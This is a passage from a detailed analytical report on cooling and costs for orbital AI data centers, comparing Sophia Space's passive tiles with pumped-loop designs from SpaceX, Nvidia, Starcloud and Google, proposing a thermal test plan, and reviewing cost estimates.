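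The lower projection assumes a carbon fiber composite panel 1.5 millimetres thick, weighing 2.4 kilograms per square metre. Pumps, pipes and fluid add 50 percent, for a total of 3.6 kilograms. At 20 °C, each square metre rejects 633 watts, or about 175 watts per kilogram. The higher projection assumes a lighter honeycomb panel at 40 °C, which rejects 866 watts per square metre and weighs 2.4 kilograms per square metre in total. Forethought calls these radiators passive, but the pumps make them part of an active system.

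The closest hardware to these panels that Forethought cites is a set of ground-tested carbon composite radiators from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The test results imply around 90 watts per kilogram for a complete system, about half the lower projection.

The station's radiators weigh about 77 kilograms per kilowatt of heat. A system at Marshall's level would weigh about 11, and the two projected systems about 6 and 3. A tile with 60-watt chips needs about 3 kilograms of graphite per kilowatt, or about 6 kilograms in total with a 0.3-millimetre aluminum layer as its radiator. A tile with small chips is therefore about as light as the projected pumped systems, and it doesn't need a new kind of radiator panel. It loses that advantage with 700-watt chips and a solid spreader, because the graphite alone then weighs 47 kilograms per kilowatt.

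### SpaceX and Nvidia

SpaceX has chosen pumped liquid for AI1, the satellite from which it plans to build its Starmind constellation. SpaceX's *STARMIND* lists an average computing load of 120 kilowatts, a peak of 150, and 70 kilowatts per ton of satellite. The radiators cover 110 square metres and have redundant pumped loops and debris shielding, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*, which took the details from SpaceX's website. TechSpot suggested that the coolant is more likely to be ammonia than water. The first prototypes are due to fly in early 2027.

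A rough calculation puts the panels' mean temperature at about 56 °C at the average load of 120 kilowatts and 73 °C at the peak of 150, assuming that both faces radiate and all the computing power turns into heat in the loop. The 110 square metres must count only one face of each panel, because if it counted both, the mean temperature would be about 114 °C, which the chips couldn't survive. 56 °C is near the top of Forethought's range for coolant, and 73 °C is above it. SpaceX could still reach 150 kilowatts in short bursts, while the liquid and metal absorb some of the heat, or use chips that tolerate warmer coolant.

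The radiators also have to be light. At 70 kilowatts per ton, AI1 would weigh 1.7 tonnes if SpaceX based that figure on average power, or 2.1 tonnes if it used peak power. Radiators like the station's would weigh more than 9 tonnes for 120 kilowatts. Panels and plumbing at Forethought's 2.4 to 3.6 kilograms per square metre would weigh between 260 and 400 kilograms, which could fit within AI1's total mass. AI1 therefore needs radiators about this light, which nobody has yet flown at this scale.

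Quartz (2026) reported that the satellite's solar panels produce 250 watts per square metre. To supply 150 kilowatts, the panels would need an area of about 600 square metres, more than five times that of the radiators, so they determine most of the satellite's size.

In August, NVIDIA said that the first Starmind satellite would use a version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA (2026) is aiming for the orbital version, Kyber Galaxy, to have a third of the rack's mass and volume. GeekRadar points out that this target covers only the computing package, not the radiators, solar arrays or communications.

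In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company and its partners still had to solve cooling in a vacuum, The Jerusalem Post reported. In the December announcement, Nvidia gave the solution as "liquid-cooling loops and deployable radiators" (NVIDIA, 2026, quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space*). Nvidia says its partners provide the platform's spacecraft, solar arrays and cooling.

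A load of 120 kilowatts across 72 GPUs is about 1.7 kilowatts each, including a share of the other electronics. If each GPU's 1.7 kilowatts entered a solid spreader at one spot, the tile would need graphite 18 millimetres thick, or about 130 kilograms per kilowatt. No version of the tile in the patent application could cool this computer unless its processors were spread over about 400 square metres.

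### Starcloud and Google

Starcloud has asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to 88,000 satellites. Behind the Black's *A new startup proposes a giant 88,000 satellite data center constellation* reports that the company has flown one small demonstration satellite and plans a larger one, with a cluster of processors, for 2027. Forethought describes Starcloud's long-term design as a central spine with docking ports, to which rockets would deliver computing modules of about 40 megawatts each. Each module would need about 34,000 square metres of radiator at 60 °C, a square 186 metres on a side, and only pumped fluid could plausibly carry that much heat that far.

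Google's Suncatcher project would fly many satellites in close formation, each with Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Its prototype reportedly carries four TPUs on about 1 kilowatt of power and runs one of them for roughly 20 minutes at a time. Such a short run is weak evidence about continuous cooling, because the satellite's structure could absorb the heat and radiate it away later, even if its radiator were too small for continuous work. A chip that draws 250 watts releases 300 kilojoules in 20 minutes, enough to warm 10 kilograms of aluminum by about 33 degrees. The 20-minute limit might equally come from the batteries.

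A Google patent, US 12,790,035, describes a processor beside a solar panel, with heat pipes that carry away the processor's heat. This design is closer to the tile than to AI1, because the heat travels a short distance without a pump. Heat pipes could allow a processor as powerful as a TPU to work in such a layout without a thick slab of graphite.

### Does central cooling fail at high power?

When Alkalai told GeekWire that central cooling becomes almost impossible above a certain power, he didn't say what that power was.

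The geometry partly supports his claim. Doubling the heat doubles the coolant flow, so the pipes need twice the cross-section, and they also have to be longer to serve a larger radiator. The mass of the main pipes grows with the power multiplied by its square root, so a satellite with 100 times the power needs 10 times the pipe mass per kilowatt.

The table gives the result for liquid ammonia that flows at 2 metres per second and warms by 10 degrees. It assumes that the main pipes run out and back along one side of a square radiator at 60 °C.

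| Heat | Side of radiator | Width of main pipe | Liquid in main pipes, per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 10 m | 5 cm | 0.2 kg |
| 1 MW | 29 m | 15 cm | 0.6 kg |
| 40 MW | 186 m | 95 cm | 3.7 kg |

The pipe walls would add perhaps a third. At 1 megawatt, the power of a whole module in the patent application, the main pipes are a small part of the cooling system's mass. At 40 megawatts, they hold about 150 tonnes of ammonia and outweigh the radiator panels. Such a spacecraft would be very awkward to build, although its designer could divide the heat among many smaller loops, each with its own section of radiator. Alkalai is right about the trend, but the problem occurs at powers far above those of any satellite that SpaceX or Sophia Space has described.

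More importantly, an operator can add computing power by launching more satellites of the same size, as SpaceX plans to do, so cooling each one gets no harder. The 100-megawatt data center in the patent application would take 833 AI1 satellites instead of 100 modules. Many more spacecraft would have to avoid each other, but none would be a 60-metre-wide sheet that gravity tends to turn. Jobs that need the fastest connections could run on the 72 GPUs inside a single satellite.

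Alkalai's argument is more persuasive against Starcloud's 40-megawatt modules. Against AI1, Sophia Space has a better argument in what happens when something breaks.

### Leaks, pumps and repairs

In July 2010, a failed pump shut down half of the space station's external cooling. The crew had to switch off equipment, and astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the pump. In 2013, spacewalkers dealt with an ammonia leak in May and replaced another faulty pump unit in December. The station has kept its cooling running for more than two decades partly because people were there to repair it, but an AI1 will have no crew.

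Uncrewed spacecraft have used pumped loops too. NASA's Curiosity rover has relied on one, with a spare pump on board, since it landed on Mars in 2012, and the Parker Solar Probe cools its solar arrays with pumped water. These systems are good evidence that pumps can run for years without maintenance, but they handle a few kilowatts rather than 120, so they are weaker evidence that a large folding radiator would work.

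If the pump stopped, a 1.7-kilowatt processor on a cold plate with a kilogram of copper would warm by about 4 degrees per second. The satellite would have to switch to its spare loop or turn off the processor within seconds. By contrast, a tile with an extra 100 watts of heat to shed warms by about a degree per minute.

Debris is a small risk compared with chip failure. Suppose a damaging fragment hits each square metre once in 10,000 years, the rate assumed for the tiles. The radiators on 833 AI1 satellites would then take about nine hits a year. If tubes fill a tenth of the panel area, about one of those hits would cause a leak. Even if every leak disabled a whole satellite, the operator would lose about 0.1 percent of its computing power a year. With tiles, the loss would be about a tenth of that. Both figures are far below the 9 percent of chips that Forethought expects to fail each year.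 Forethought also found no confirmed loss of a Starlink satellite to debris in about 27,000 satellite-years, though those satellites have no liquid radiators of this size.

Faults that appear in every copy of a design are more serious. A weak seal in a radiator hinge could drain one AI1 after another, and redundant loops would help little if both had the same seal. Tiles have no liquid to lose, but thousands of them could share a poor bond between chip and spreader. Heat pipes fall between the two. Each pipe holds its own small supply of liquid, so a leak affects only that pipe, and manufacturers have decades of experience sealing them for communications satellites.

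### Which conditions favor each

| | Tile with solid spreader | Heat pipes | Pumped loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass per kilowatt of heat | 3 to 6 kg with 60 W chips, about 50 kg with 700 W chips | About 7 kg with 700 W chips | 77 kg on the station, 3 to 6 kg projected |
| Practical chip power | Up to about 90 W, or 155 W with thicker graphite | Up to about 1 kW, close to the radiator | Any current AI chip |
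| What one cooling failure can disable | One processor or tile | One processor | A whole satellite, unless a spare loop works |
| Leaks | None | One sealed pipe | One whole loop |
| Repair | None | None | By astronauts on the station, none on AI1 |
| Flight record | None | Decades on satellites | Decades on the station, a few kilowatts on uncrewed craft |

**One or two small processors** may need none of these designs. Planet Labs already uses the Jetson AGX Orin on its Pelican imaging satellites, according to NVIDIA, and other companies sell Orin computers for satellites. A 60-watt module can pass its heat into the satellite's frame and outer panels. Cooling at this size is a familiar problem, so Sophia Space's single tile will have to compete with Orin computers on price, power and convenience.

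Tiles are more attractive for a customer who wants dozens or hundreds of small processors. An ordinary satellite body soon runs out of surface to cool them, and NASA's guide to thermal control on small satellites lists limited outside area, volume and power among the main difficulties. In an array of tiles, each processor comes with its own surface and solar cells. The array suits work that divides easily and owners who would accept losing a few processors every year to avoid any risk of losing them all at once.

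Pumped loops suit large AI models, whose processors have to exchange data constantly. SpaceX and Nvidia are after that market, and a tile can't serve it well at any radiator temperature. The case for pumping weakens if lightweight radiators turn out much heavier than projected. If they only match the results of Marshall's ground tests, a pumped system would weigh about 11 kilograms per kilowatt, two to four times as much as the cooling layers of a tile with small chips. Operators who need large chips close together would probably still accept the extra mass.

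Heat pipes deserve more attention than Sophia Space gives them in its public descriptions. They suit processors of roughly 100 watts to a kilowatt that can sit within a metre or two of their radiator. That includes the processors on the more powerful tiles the company needs to reach 1 megawatt with 2,500 tiles. On a tile with four 100-watt processors, a few short heat pipes could cut the 30-degree temperature drop across the graphite by perhaps half, while adding less than a kilogram per tile.

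## Testing the tile in orbit on an Apex satellite

Sophia Space plans to fly its first tile in 2027 on a Nova, a standard satellite bus from the California company Apex. It announced the choice on 23 June 2026, along with $7 million in new funding. Alkalai told GeekWire that the flight will be "the first-ever tech demo of a tile with four GPUs."

The stated purpose of the flight is to test computing. According to Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $7M, Taps Apex for 2027 Demo Flight*, the tile will receive data from the satellite's sensors, and engineers will test whether it can run AI models that process images. DeMillo said in Via Satellite's *Sophia Space Raises $7M, Selects Apex Space Bus for Orbital Compute Demo* that customers, whom the company has not named, will also run tests. The June announcement from Sophia Space (2026) does not specify the orbit, the tile's power source or any temperatures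 the company intends to measure.

Figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations. They use the same assumptions as the earlier temperature estimates, except where the text gives others.

### What Nova can carry

Apex says its Nova satellite can carry a payload of up to 300 kilograms and supply it with an average of 1 kilowatt of power, even after seven years in orbit. At 5 kilograms per square metre, one tile would use less than 2 percent of the mass allowance, and four 60-watt processors would draw 240 watts.

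Volume is a tighter constraint, because the payload has to fit within 965 by 1,185 by 1,000 millimetres on a shared Falcon 9 launch. A tile one metre square is slightly too wide to lie flat in that space, but it fits if tilted by a little more than 15 degrees. It would then need a hinge or an arm to reach its working position. *Payload* reported in February that customers would be able to attach tiles to their satellites with an arm.

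An arm would also help the cooling, because a radiator bolted flat against the bus would have no view of space. Even with an arm, if a bus at 20 °C filled a tenth of the radiator's view, it would heat the radiator by up to 38 watts per square metre, nearly as much as the Earth does.

The tile will be on an early flight of Nova, a new bus whose first flight Apex dates to 2026. If the bus fails, the flight will provide no evidence about the tile. Apex's smaller Aries bus reached orbit in March 2024 and was still working a year later, according to *Apex*, a profile of the company (Van Praet, 2026). Van Praet also reports that fewer than 57 percent of small satellite missions between 2009 and 2016 succeeded.

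Van Praet says Nova's price starts at $6 million, so the new funding would cover little more than the bus. The money comes through SAFEs, agreements in which investors pay now for shares that will be priced in a later funding round. Payload puts the company's total funding at $22 million, which also has to pay for the launch, the tile, a larger staff and a production line.

### Whose power the tile will use

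The tile will probably run on its own solar cells. In February, Payload called TILEs "non-parasitic", meaning that they neither draw power from the host satellite nor supply it. Aviation Week's article about this flight also described a TILE as having solar panels. But Sophia Space has not confirmed that the tile will power itself on the Nova flight. The satellite bus has ample power for four processors, so engineers might connect the tile to it as a backup.

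The power source determines whether the flight tests the thermal break. A tile that powers itself has to face the Sun, so its radiator's temperature depends on how well the break works. The table gives that temperature for a one-square-metre tile in a dawn-dusk orbit at 800 kilometres.

| Power the electronics use | Radiator, gap with reflective surfaces | Radiator, gap with plain surfaces | Radiator, no break |
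|---|---|---|---|
| 240 W | 5 °C | 43 °C | 64 °C |
| 100 W | −31 °C | 34 °C | 64 °C |
| None | −74 °C | 27 °C | 64 °C |

If a tile drew 240 watts from the bus and its front was shielded from the Sun, its radiator would be at about 1 °C whichever gap it had. Such a flight could test the heat spreader and the radiator, but not the thermal break or whether hot solar cells can supply enough power for the processors.

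Even on a self-powered tile, working processors would be weak evidence that the thermal break works. With a plain gap and 60 watts per processor, the chips would reach about 83 °C, well below the 99 °C at which NVIDIA's module slows down, so the demonstration could process every image correctly even if the thermal break hardly worked.

### The software trial on Kepler satellites

Sophia Space's software reached orbit first. On 18 November 2026, Sophia Space announced that it had installed SOOS, its operating system for tiles, on several Kepler Communications satellites. The company called this an initial demonstration. It did not identify the satellites or release any measurements, EconoTimes reported.

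Payload reported, according to EconoTimes, that SOOS ran on several processors aboard each of two satellites and moved between them over an optical link. Payload also reported that Sophia Space had a customer and had extended its contract with Kepler. None of this was in the company's announcement. The technical details are plausible because they resemble the plan The American Bazaar described earlier, to run SOOS across six GPUs on two spacecraft.

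The trial may be narrower than the companies first intended. In April, Norris reported in *Sophia To Collaborate With Kepler On Orbital Demonstration* that Sophia Space would demonstrate both software and hardware in orbit, starting later in the year. EconoTimes says the same agreement covers software and computing nodes in the fourth quarter. The November announcement was about software.

This trial could not confirm that the tile's cooling works, because it used Kepler's processors. Each of Kepler's ten new satellites weighs about 300 kilograms and carries its own computing modules with several GPUs, according to Converge Digest. Kepler's hardware removes the GPUs' heat without a tile, graphite spreader or thermal break. SOOS may not have been able to control how hard the processors worked. Payload's *Sophia Space and Kepler Sign Agreement to Demo ODC Tech* said that SOOS would run in an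 isolated container, which limits what a program can reach on the host computer.

If SOOS did move between satellites while running, the trial tested something close to what it must do when a tile overheats and its work has to go elsewhere. Measurements of how long the move took and whether any work was lost would make the trial useful evidence of how well SOOS could handle overheating.

### A test plan for the cooling

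Much of the thermal claim can be tested before launch. Payload reported that Sophia Space planned to build its first two TILEs and begin ground tests in 2026. A vacuum chamber is a good substitute for deep space if its walls are cooled to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about −196 °C, because they then radiate only about 2 watts per square metre back at the tile. Lamps can stand in for the Sun. The flight also exposes the tile to launch vibration, a changing view of the Earth, and months of radiation and temperature cycles.

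Before launch, Sophia Space should publish the temperature it expects at each sensor at several power levels and Sun angles. A thermal model has enough adjustable quantities, such as how well each joint conducts heat, that an engineer can make it fit almost any result after the test.

The tile needs temperature sensors on each chip, on the spreader both beside the chips and far from them, and at the middle and edge of the radiator. Together, their readings can help distinguish between faults. If a chip gets hotter while the spreader beside it stays cool, the joint between them has probably failed. If every part warms by a similar amount at the same power, the radiator's coating may have worn. If the radiator stays warm when the processors slow down, heat may be leaking through the thermal break.

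That last comparison is the most revealing because lowering the power from 240 to 100 watts should cool a radiator behind a reflective gap by about 36 degrees, but one behind a plain gap by only 9. Running at 100 watts is also safer than switching everything off, which could let the electronics get too cold.

All four processors should run at full power together, and the company should report that power in watts. Alkalai's description, "four GPUs," doesn't specify it. Some of Nvidia's smaller Orin modules draw about 25 watts, and a tile with four of those would be much easier to cool than one with four 60-watt modules. Engineers should also stop SOOS from moving work off a hot processor during this test, because moving the work could hide a cooling problem. Each chip's clock speed would show whether it had slowed down to avoid overheating.

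Each run must last until temperatures settle. A 5-kilogram tile would complete about 70 percent of its warming in 20 minutes and 97 percent in an hour. A week at full power, or roughly 100 orbits, would also reveal slower changes and repeat the test under slightly different conditions.

The orbit could matter more than any of this. Nova can operate between 500 and 1,100 kilometres, including in dawn-dusk orbits, but shared launches often go to other sun-synchronous orbits. In an orbit that passes over the Earth's noon side, the back of a Sun-facing tile would point straight at the sunlit Earth. At 500 kilometres, infrared and reflected sunlight would then add about 256 watts per square metre to a white radiator, compared with 47 in a dawn-dusk orbit. A 240-watt tile would warm towards 44 °C, even with a good thermal break.

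Such an orbit would also put the satellite in shadow for about 35 minutes of every 95. Running at 240 watts throughout would need about 140 watt-hours from the battery and 380 watts from the solar cells in sunlight. Pointing the sensors would also be awkward, because a camera has to face the ground while the tile faces the Sun. In a dawn-dusk orbit the Sun is off to one side, so a tile on that side of the satellite can face it while the camera faces the ground.

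Temperature readings are therefore hard to interpret without the satellite's orientation and the times when it entered and left shadow. Nova can supply both, and it can hold its pointing to within 50 arcseconds, far more precisely than a tile needs. Fifty sensors read once a second would produce about 9 megabytes a day, which even the slow radio on the basic Nova could send in about nine minutes.

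The same records could show how much of the tile's electricity reaches its processors. In June, DeMillo told Via Satellite that half the power in a system with a heat pump goes to cooling, but the figures he gave Payload in February implied about a third. Sophia Space can measure the comparable figure for its own tile by metering the output of the cells and the input to each processor.

Last, the company should repeat the full-power test for at least six months, comparing runs at similar angles to the Sun and the Earth. Even moderate wear to the radiator's coating would then show up as a temperature rise of several degrees.

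### What would count as success

The thermal design would pass if a self-powered tile ran all four processors at their full rated power for a week without slowing, and its radiator stayed within 10 degrees of the published prediction at both high and reduced power. At these temperatures, a 10-degree difference means an error of about 15 percent in the heat the radiator sheds. After six months, the tile should still be within about 10 degrees of its first results. These thresholds are a judgment, and a company with a well-tested model could reasonably set tighter ones.

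If the tile passes the test, the result would also support the thermal design of larger arrays. The exposed edges of a single tile add only about 4 percent to its radiating area, so a tile surrounded by others should run at nearly the same temperature. But a 240-watt test would not directly cover the 400-watt tile that Sophia Space needs for its megawatt array. Nova has power to spare and can run heaters on a payload, so heaters beside the processors could supply the other 160 watts, which should bring the radiator to about 35 °C.

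The test would be a partial success if the processors kept working but one of the other conditions failed. If the radiator settled at 43 °C instead of 5 °C, a customer with four 60-watt processors might not care. But on a 400-watt tile with the same plain gap, the base of each processor would reach about 83 °C, just over NVIDIA's 80 °C limit for its current module, so the company would have to improve the break before building the denser version. A tile that passed only on the bus's power, or only in short runs, would also leave a large part of the design untested.

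The test would fail if the processors had to slow down or shut off at their rated power while the tile was pointing correctly, or if temperatures kept rising towards their limits over the months. One overheated chip above a cool radiator would suggest a bad joint, which better manufacturing might fix, but four overheated chips above a hot radiator would be a much more serious problem for the design.

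Sophia Space could also finish the flight and publish only pictures that the tile had processed. Those pictures would show that its computers work in orbit, which other companies' satellites with Orin modules have already shown, but they would provide no new evidence about the thermal claim.

### How the dates have moved

Aerospace America reported after DeMillo's talk in January 2026 that Sophia Space's products would be available in 2027. By July, Alkalai was telling GeekWire that the first sales would come in 2028. But the flight date in the company's statements has stayed the same or moved slightly earlier.

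| Step | Earlier in 2026 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| First tile in orbit | Late 2027 or early 2028 (February), second half of 2027 (April) | 2027 (July) |
| First sales | 2027 (January) | 2028 (July) |
| First constellation | By 2030, described as orbital data centers (June) | Four to six satellites in 2029–2030 (July) |
| Large data centers | 2030s (February) | "In the new decade" (July) |

In June, Via Satellite described the Nova flight as a step towards orbital data centers "by 2030". That date fits only if the test constellation counts as a data center. Alkalai said the constellation was meant to demonstrate "the end-to-end system", with larger numbers of satellites and tiles to follow.

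In September the plan grew to ten satellites. Sophia Space (2026) announced a "$300 million financing framework" with SLI, a leasing company that the Libra Group set up in 2023. That is $30 million per satellite, five times the starting price of a Nova. In February, GeekWire had published Sophia Space's picture of a satellite with 40 tiles. At 5 kilograms each, the tiles would weigh 200 kilograms, within Nova's limit, though they would have to fold into a small space. Apex recommends its larger Comet bus for orbital data centers.

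It is unclear whether the SLI terms are binding, because the announcement says only that the companies "set terms" for a "planned" constellation. By contrast, ReOrbit, a satellite maker, announced that it had signed a €150 million contract with SLI. For two satellites from AscendArc, SLI announced "heads of agreement", which normally set out the main terms before a full contract. Sophia Space's wording is closer to the AscendArc announcement, so the $300 million is best treated as planned financing until the companies announce a signed lease or purchase.

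Boyle describes the arrangement as a long-term operating lease, in which the leasing company normally owns the equipment and bears the risk of it losing value early. SLI would therefore have good reason to wait for results from the Nova flight before paying for ten satellites.

Two other agreements could help with later steps. Redwire's experience with roll-out solar arrays could help with unfolding large arrays, which a flight with one tile won't test. The weather project with MIT Lincoln Laboratory could provide work for the satellites to do. That project is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) that Sophia Space (2026) announced in October. Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment through a CRADA but can't pay its partner, so the agreement shouldn't be counted as funding or a sale.

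This schedule leaves Sophia Space little time to learn from the first tile. If the tile launches at the end of 2027, the company won't have six months of temperature data until mid-2028, when it may already be selling tiles. The company expects to replace the hardware every six years, but this flight could not show that it lasts that long until late 2033.

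## What cooling contributes to the cost of computing in orbit

A successful test flight would show that a tile stays cool, but a data center made of tiles might still not be worth buying. Cooling is a small part of the total in the most detailed cost estimate for orbital computing. Launch prices, satellite prices and the working life of the chips all matter more. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations. Most of the estimates are for 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing, ten times the power of the data center in the patent application.

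### Forethought's estimate

In May 2026, Forethought's *Will we really put data centers in space* compared the cost of 1 GW of AI computing on Earth and in orbit over five years. Chips and servers cost $25.6 billion in either place. On Earth, the operator also pays for buildings, electricity, cooling, staff and taxes. In orbit, the operator pays for solar panels, radiators, satellite bodies and launch, but has very low running costs. The comparison spreads the cost of terrestrial buildings over 20 years but writes off everything in orbit after five.

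| Scenario | Launch price per kg | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid power | – | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar panels with gas backup | – | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, conservative | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, median | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic | $50 | $30.3 billion |

Radiators make up 4.5 percent of the cost in the conservative case and about 2 percent in the median one. If cooling were free, the conservative total would fall to $46 billion, still more than $8 billion above the cost on Earth. In the median case, orbit is cheaper even with the radiators included. Better cooling therefore doesn't change whether orbit or Earth is cheaper in either case, although bad cooling could. Forethought calculates that radiators as heavy as the space station's would add $3.5 billion at $100 per kilogram, enough to make orbit slightly more expensive than using grid power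 on Earth.

Forethought's threshold of $250 per kilogram covers only the cost of power. A solar array like Starlink's that supplies 1 kilowatt continuously for five years costs $1,198 to build and weighs 17.56 kilograms. Off-grid solar power with gas backup on Earth costs $5,590 for the same kilowatt. The two are equal when the launch price L satisfies

1,198 + 17.56 × L = 5,590

which gives L ≈ $250 per kilogram. The equation contains no radiators, chips or satellite bodies. With everything included, Forethought puts the break-even price near $100, compared with about $1,500 today. It expects SpaceX's Starship to reach $100 if each vehicle flies about ten times.

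Even $100 might not be low enough, because the model also assumes cheap satellites. A reader in the forum discussion of *Will we really put data centers in space* objected that about $4 billion had to cover propulsion, guidance, data links, batteries and assembly for thousands of spacecraft. Deutsche Bank's figures support the objection. Its analysts expect satellite hardware other than computers to cost about $50,000 per kilowatt in 2027 and $13,000 in 2029, according to Long (2026), in *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. At $13,000 per kilowatt, the hardware for 1 GW would cost $13 billion. Forethought's comparable figure, including solar panels and radiators, is roughly $6 billion. Using the bank's price would raise the median total to well over $40 billion, making Earth cheaper again.

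### Why other estimates are higher

The consultancy ABI Research estimates that a GPU-year (one graphics processor working for one year) costs at least ten times as much in orbit as on Earth. Published ratios vary widely, partly because some estimates leave out the chips. The chips cost the same in both places, so leaving them out raises the ratio of orbital to ground cost. The table adds Forethought's $25.6 billion for chips to the two estimates that exclude them.

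| Estimate for 1 GW | Launch price per kg | Orbit | Earth | Ratio | Ratio with chips added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSDPI, University of Virginia | $1,600 | $135.6 billion | $16.6 billion | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Deutsche Bank, for 2027 | $1,429 | $115 billion | $20 billion | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Forethought's conservative case, recalculated at today's launch price | $1,500 | $124 billion | $37.6 billion | 3.3 | Already included |

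Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, also arrives at a ratio of three. It estimates that 1 GW in orbit would cost $170 billion, with launch accounting for up to 60 percent, according to w.media's *Sophia Space banks US$ 7 million as space compute race heats up* (2026).

These estimates largely agree on mass. Forethought's radiator figures imply a spacecraft of about 44 kilograms per kilowatt, Deutsche Bank's costs imply about 45, and NSDPI's imply about 48. Turyshev calculates a range of 34 to 59. The estimates differ mostly in the launch cost per kilogram and the cost of building a satellite.

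NSDPI bases its $1,600 launch price on what a fully reusable Starship should cost, but the price is close to Forethought's figure for today, so NSDPI's $135.6 billion total is better read as a present-day cost than as a forecast. NSDPI also assumes that satellites spend only 60 percent of each orbit in sunlight, which would be far too low for a dawn-dusk orbit. The total comes from a public calculator by Andrew McCalip, and it depends heavily on the inputs. IBM reports a result from the same calculator of about $51 billion in orbit, compared with $16 billion on Earth.

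Today's launch price can't produce ABI's factor of ten without more pessimistic assumptions about the satellites and how much work they do. For example, the total is about $186 billion, or five times the cost on Earth, with Forethought's chips, launch at $1,500 per kilogram, satellites at Deutsche Bank's $50,000 per kilowatt, and 38 percent added to the launch and satellite costs for chips that fail. If the processors were also idle half the time, each GPU-year of actual work would cost ten times as much as on Earth. Early satellites could easily be idle that often, since Google's prototype reportedly runs a chip for only 20 minutes at a time. This calculation is one way to reach ABI's figure, not ABI's own breakdown.

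Estimates of cooling's share of the cost vary just as widely. Bleier and colleagues (2025), whom NSDPI cites, attribute over a third of an orbital data center's operating costs to cooling. They also put computing hardware at less than 1 percent of the total, while Forethought's model puts it at more than half. Radiator mass accounts for a larger share of the total when the computers cost little compared with the spacecraft. But removing a third of NSDPI's $135.6 billion would still leave about $90 billion, more than five times its figure for Earth.

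### What a tile costs to launch

Sophia Space hasn't published the mass of a TILE, so this example uses the earlier assumption of 5 kilograms per square metre, including 1.5 kilograms for the graphite spreader and aluminum radiator. Each square metre carries four 60-watt processors, or 240 watts, so a kilowatt of processors needs 4.2 square metres of tile.

| | Assumed tile | Same tile, half the cooling mass | Saving |
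|---|---|---|---|
| Mass per square metre | 5 kg | 4.25 kg | 0.75 kg |
| Mass per kilowatt | 20.8 kg | 17.7 kg | 3.1 kg |
| Launch cost per kilowatt at $1,500/kg | $31,300 | $26,600 | $4,700 |
| Launch cost per kilowatt at $250/kg | $5,200 | $4,400 | $800 |

Halving the cooling mass cuts the launch cost by 15 percent, whether the price is $1,500 or $250 per kilogram. The saving is worth some engineering effort at $1,500, but at $250 it is about 3 percent of the $25,600 that Forethought allows for each kilowatt of chips and servers. If the rest of the tile were heavier than assumed, the saving would be the same in dollars but a smaller share of the launch cost.

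The satellite bus and the structure between tiles would add to these figures. Turyshev's estimates include 5 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt for such fixed mass. Adding that would bring a spacecraft made of tiles to roughly 26 to 51 kilograms per kilowatt, which overlaps with the estimates for other designs.

Turyshev calculates that a spacecraft with a mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt can compete with a data center on Earth only if building and launching it costs at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. This assumes that the infrastructure on Earth costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. SpaceX's advertised price for a dedicated Falcon 9 launch is 3.4 to 13.5 times the per-kilogram limit, not including the cost of building the spacecraft.

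Other changes to a tile would save more than lighter cooling would. Fitting four 100-watt processors on the same square metre, with slightly thicker graphite, would reduce the mass to about 14 kilograms per kilowatt, if the solar cells could power them. Chips that did twice as much work per watt would halve the cost of launch, solar cells and cooling for each calculation. The paper behind Google's Suncatcher, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), therefore aims for the most computing per kilogram. Nvidia's target for Kyber Galaxy would reduce mass by more than the 54 percent in Forethought's optimistic scenario.

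### Costs that cooling doesn't remove

Failed chips cost more than radiators in Forethought's model. On Earth, a technician replaces a dead processor and keeps using the power supply and cooling around it, but in orbit that equipment goes to waste. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, based on a large Meta cluster, an orbital data center loses 38 percent of its chips in five years. In the model's conservative scenario, the wasted hardware and launches cost about $6.2 billion, nearly three times as much as the radiators.

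Cooling could affect cost more by extending the life of the chips than by changing the mass. Cooler chips generally last longer, and the 60-watt processors on a tile should run at about 45 °C. If that temperature reduced the failure rate from 9 to 6 percent a year, it would save about $1.8 billion per gigawatt, almost as much as the radiators cost. But nobody has shown such an effect in orbit, and many failures have nothing to do with heat.

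Radiation is a bigger problem at 800 kilometres than the patent application suggests. Forethought estimates a yearly dose there of 1,000 to 2,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) behind 10 millimetres of aluminum, compared with about 150 at 550 kilometres. When Google tested one of its TPU chips in a proton beam, memory errors began at 2,000 rads, though the chip survived 15,000. A similar chip at 800 kilometres could reach 2,000 rads in one to two years.

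A tile is only about 10 millimetres thick, so it has much less shielding than that. Putting 10 millimetres of aluminum above and below each of four Jetson AGX Orins would add about 1.9 kilograms per tile, which is more than the assumed mass of the spreader and radiator together. It would also make the tile over twice as thick. Flying lower would reduce the radiation dose but increase drag.

Radiation also flips bits in memory. Error-correcting codes repair nearly all of these flips, and Forethought expects between 0.01 and 0.1 uncorrectable errors per GPU each year in low orbit. At those rates, a 2,500-tile array with 10,000 processors would have between two such errors a week and three a day. A program that scans images could repeat the affected job.

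**Short hardware life** raises the yearly cost of everything else. The shell of a terrestrial data center lasts for decades, compared with six years for Sophia Space's hardware. Solar cells also wear out. Forethought expects cheap silicon cells to lose 8 percent of their output a year, leaving 66 percent after five years. On a satellite that pools its power, this loss roughly matches the loss of chips, so the remaining chips still have enough power. Tiles don't share power, so a tile with four working processors would have to slow them down as its solar output fell.

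Each Starlink satellite makes about 35 to 40 maneuvers a year to avoid collisions, according to Forethought. At that rate, the application's 100 modules would make about ten a day in total while staying a kilometre apart. GAO warned in April that repair by other spacecraft is still underdeveloped, so operators might retire orbital data centers sooner than other satellites, adding to debris and reentry risks. GAO also said that affordable designs may depend on solving the power, cooling and communications problems without adding too much size or launch weight. A light passive system would solve only the cooling problem.

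### Processing data where satellites collect it

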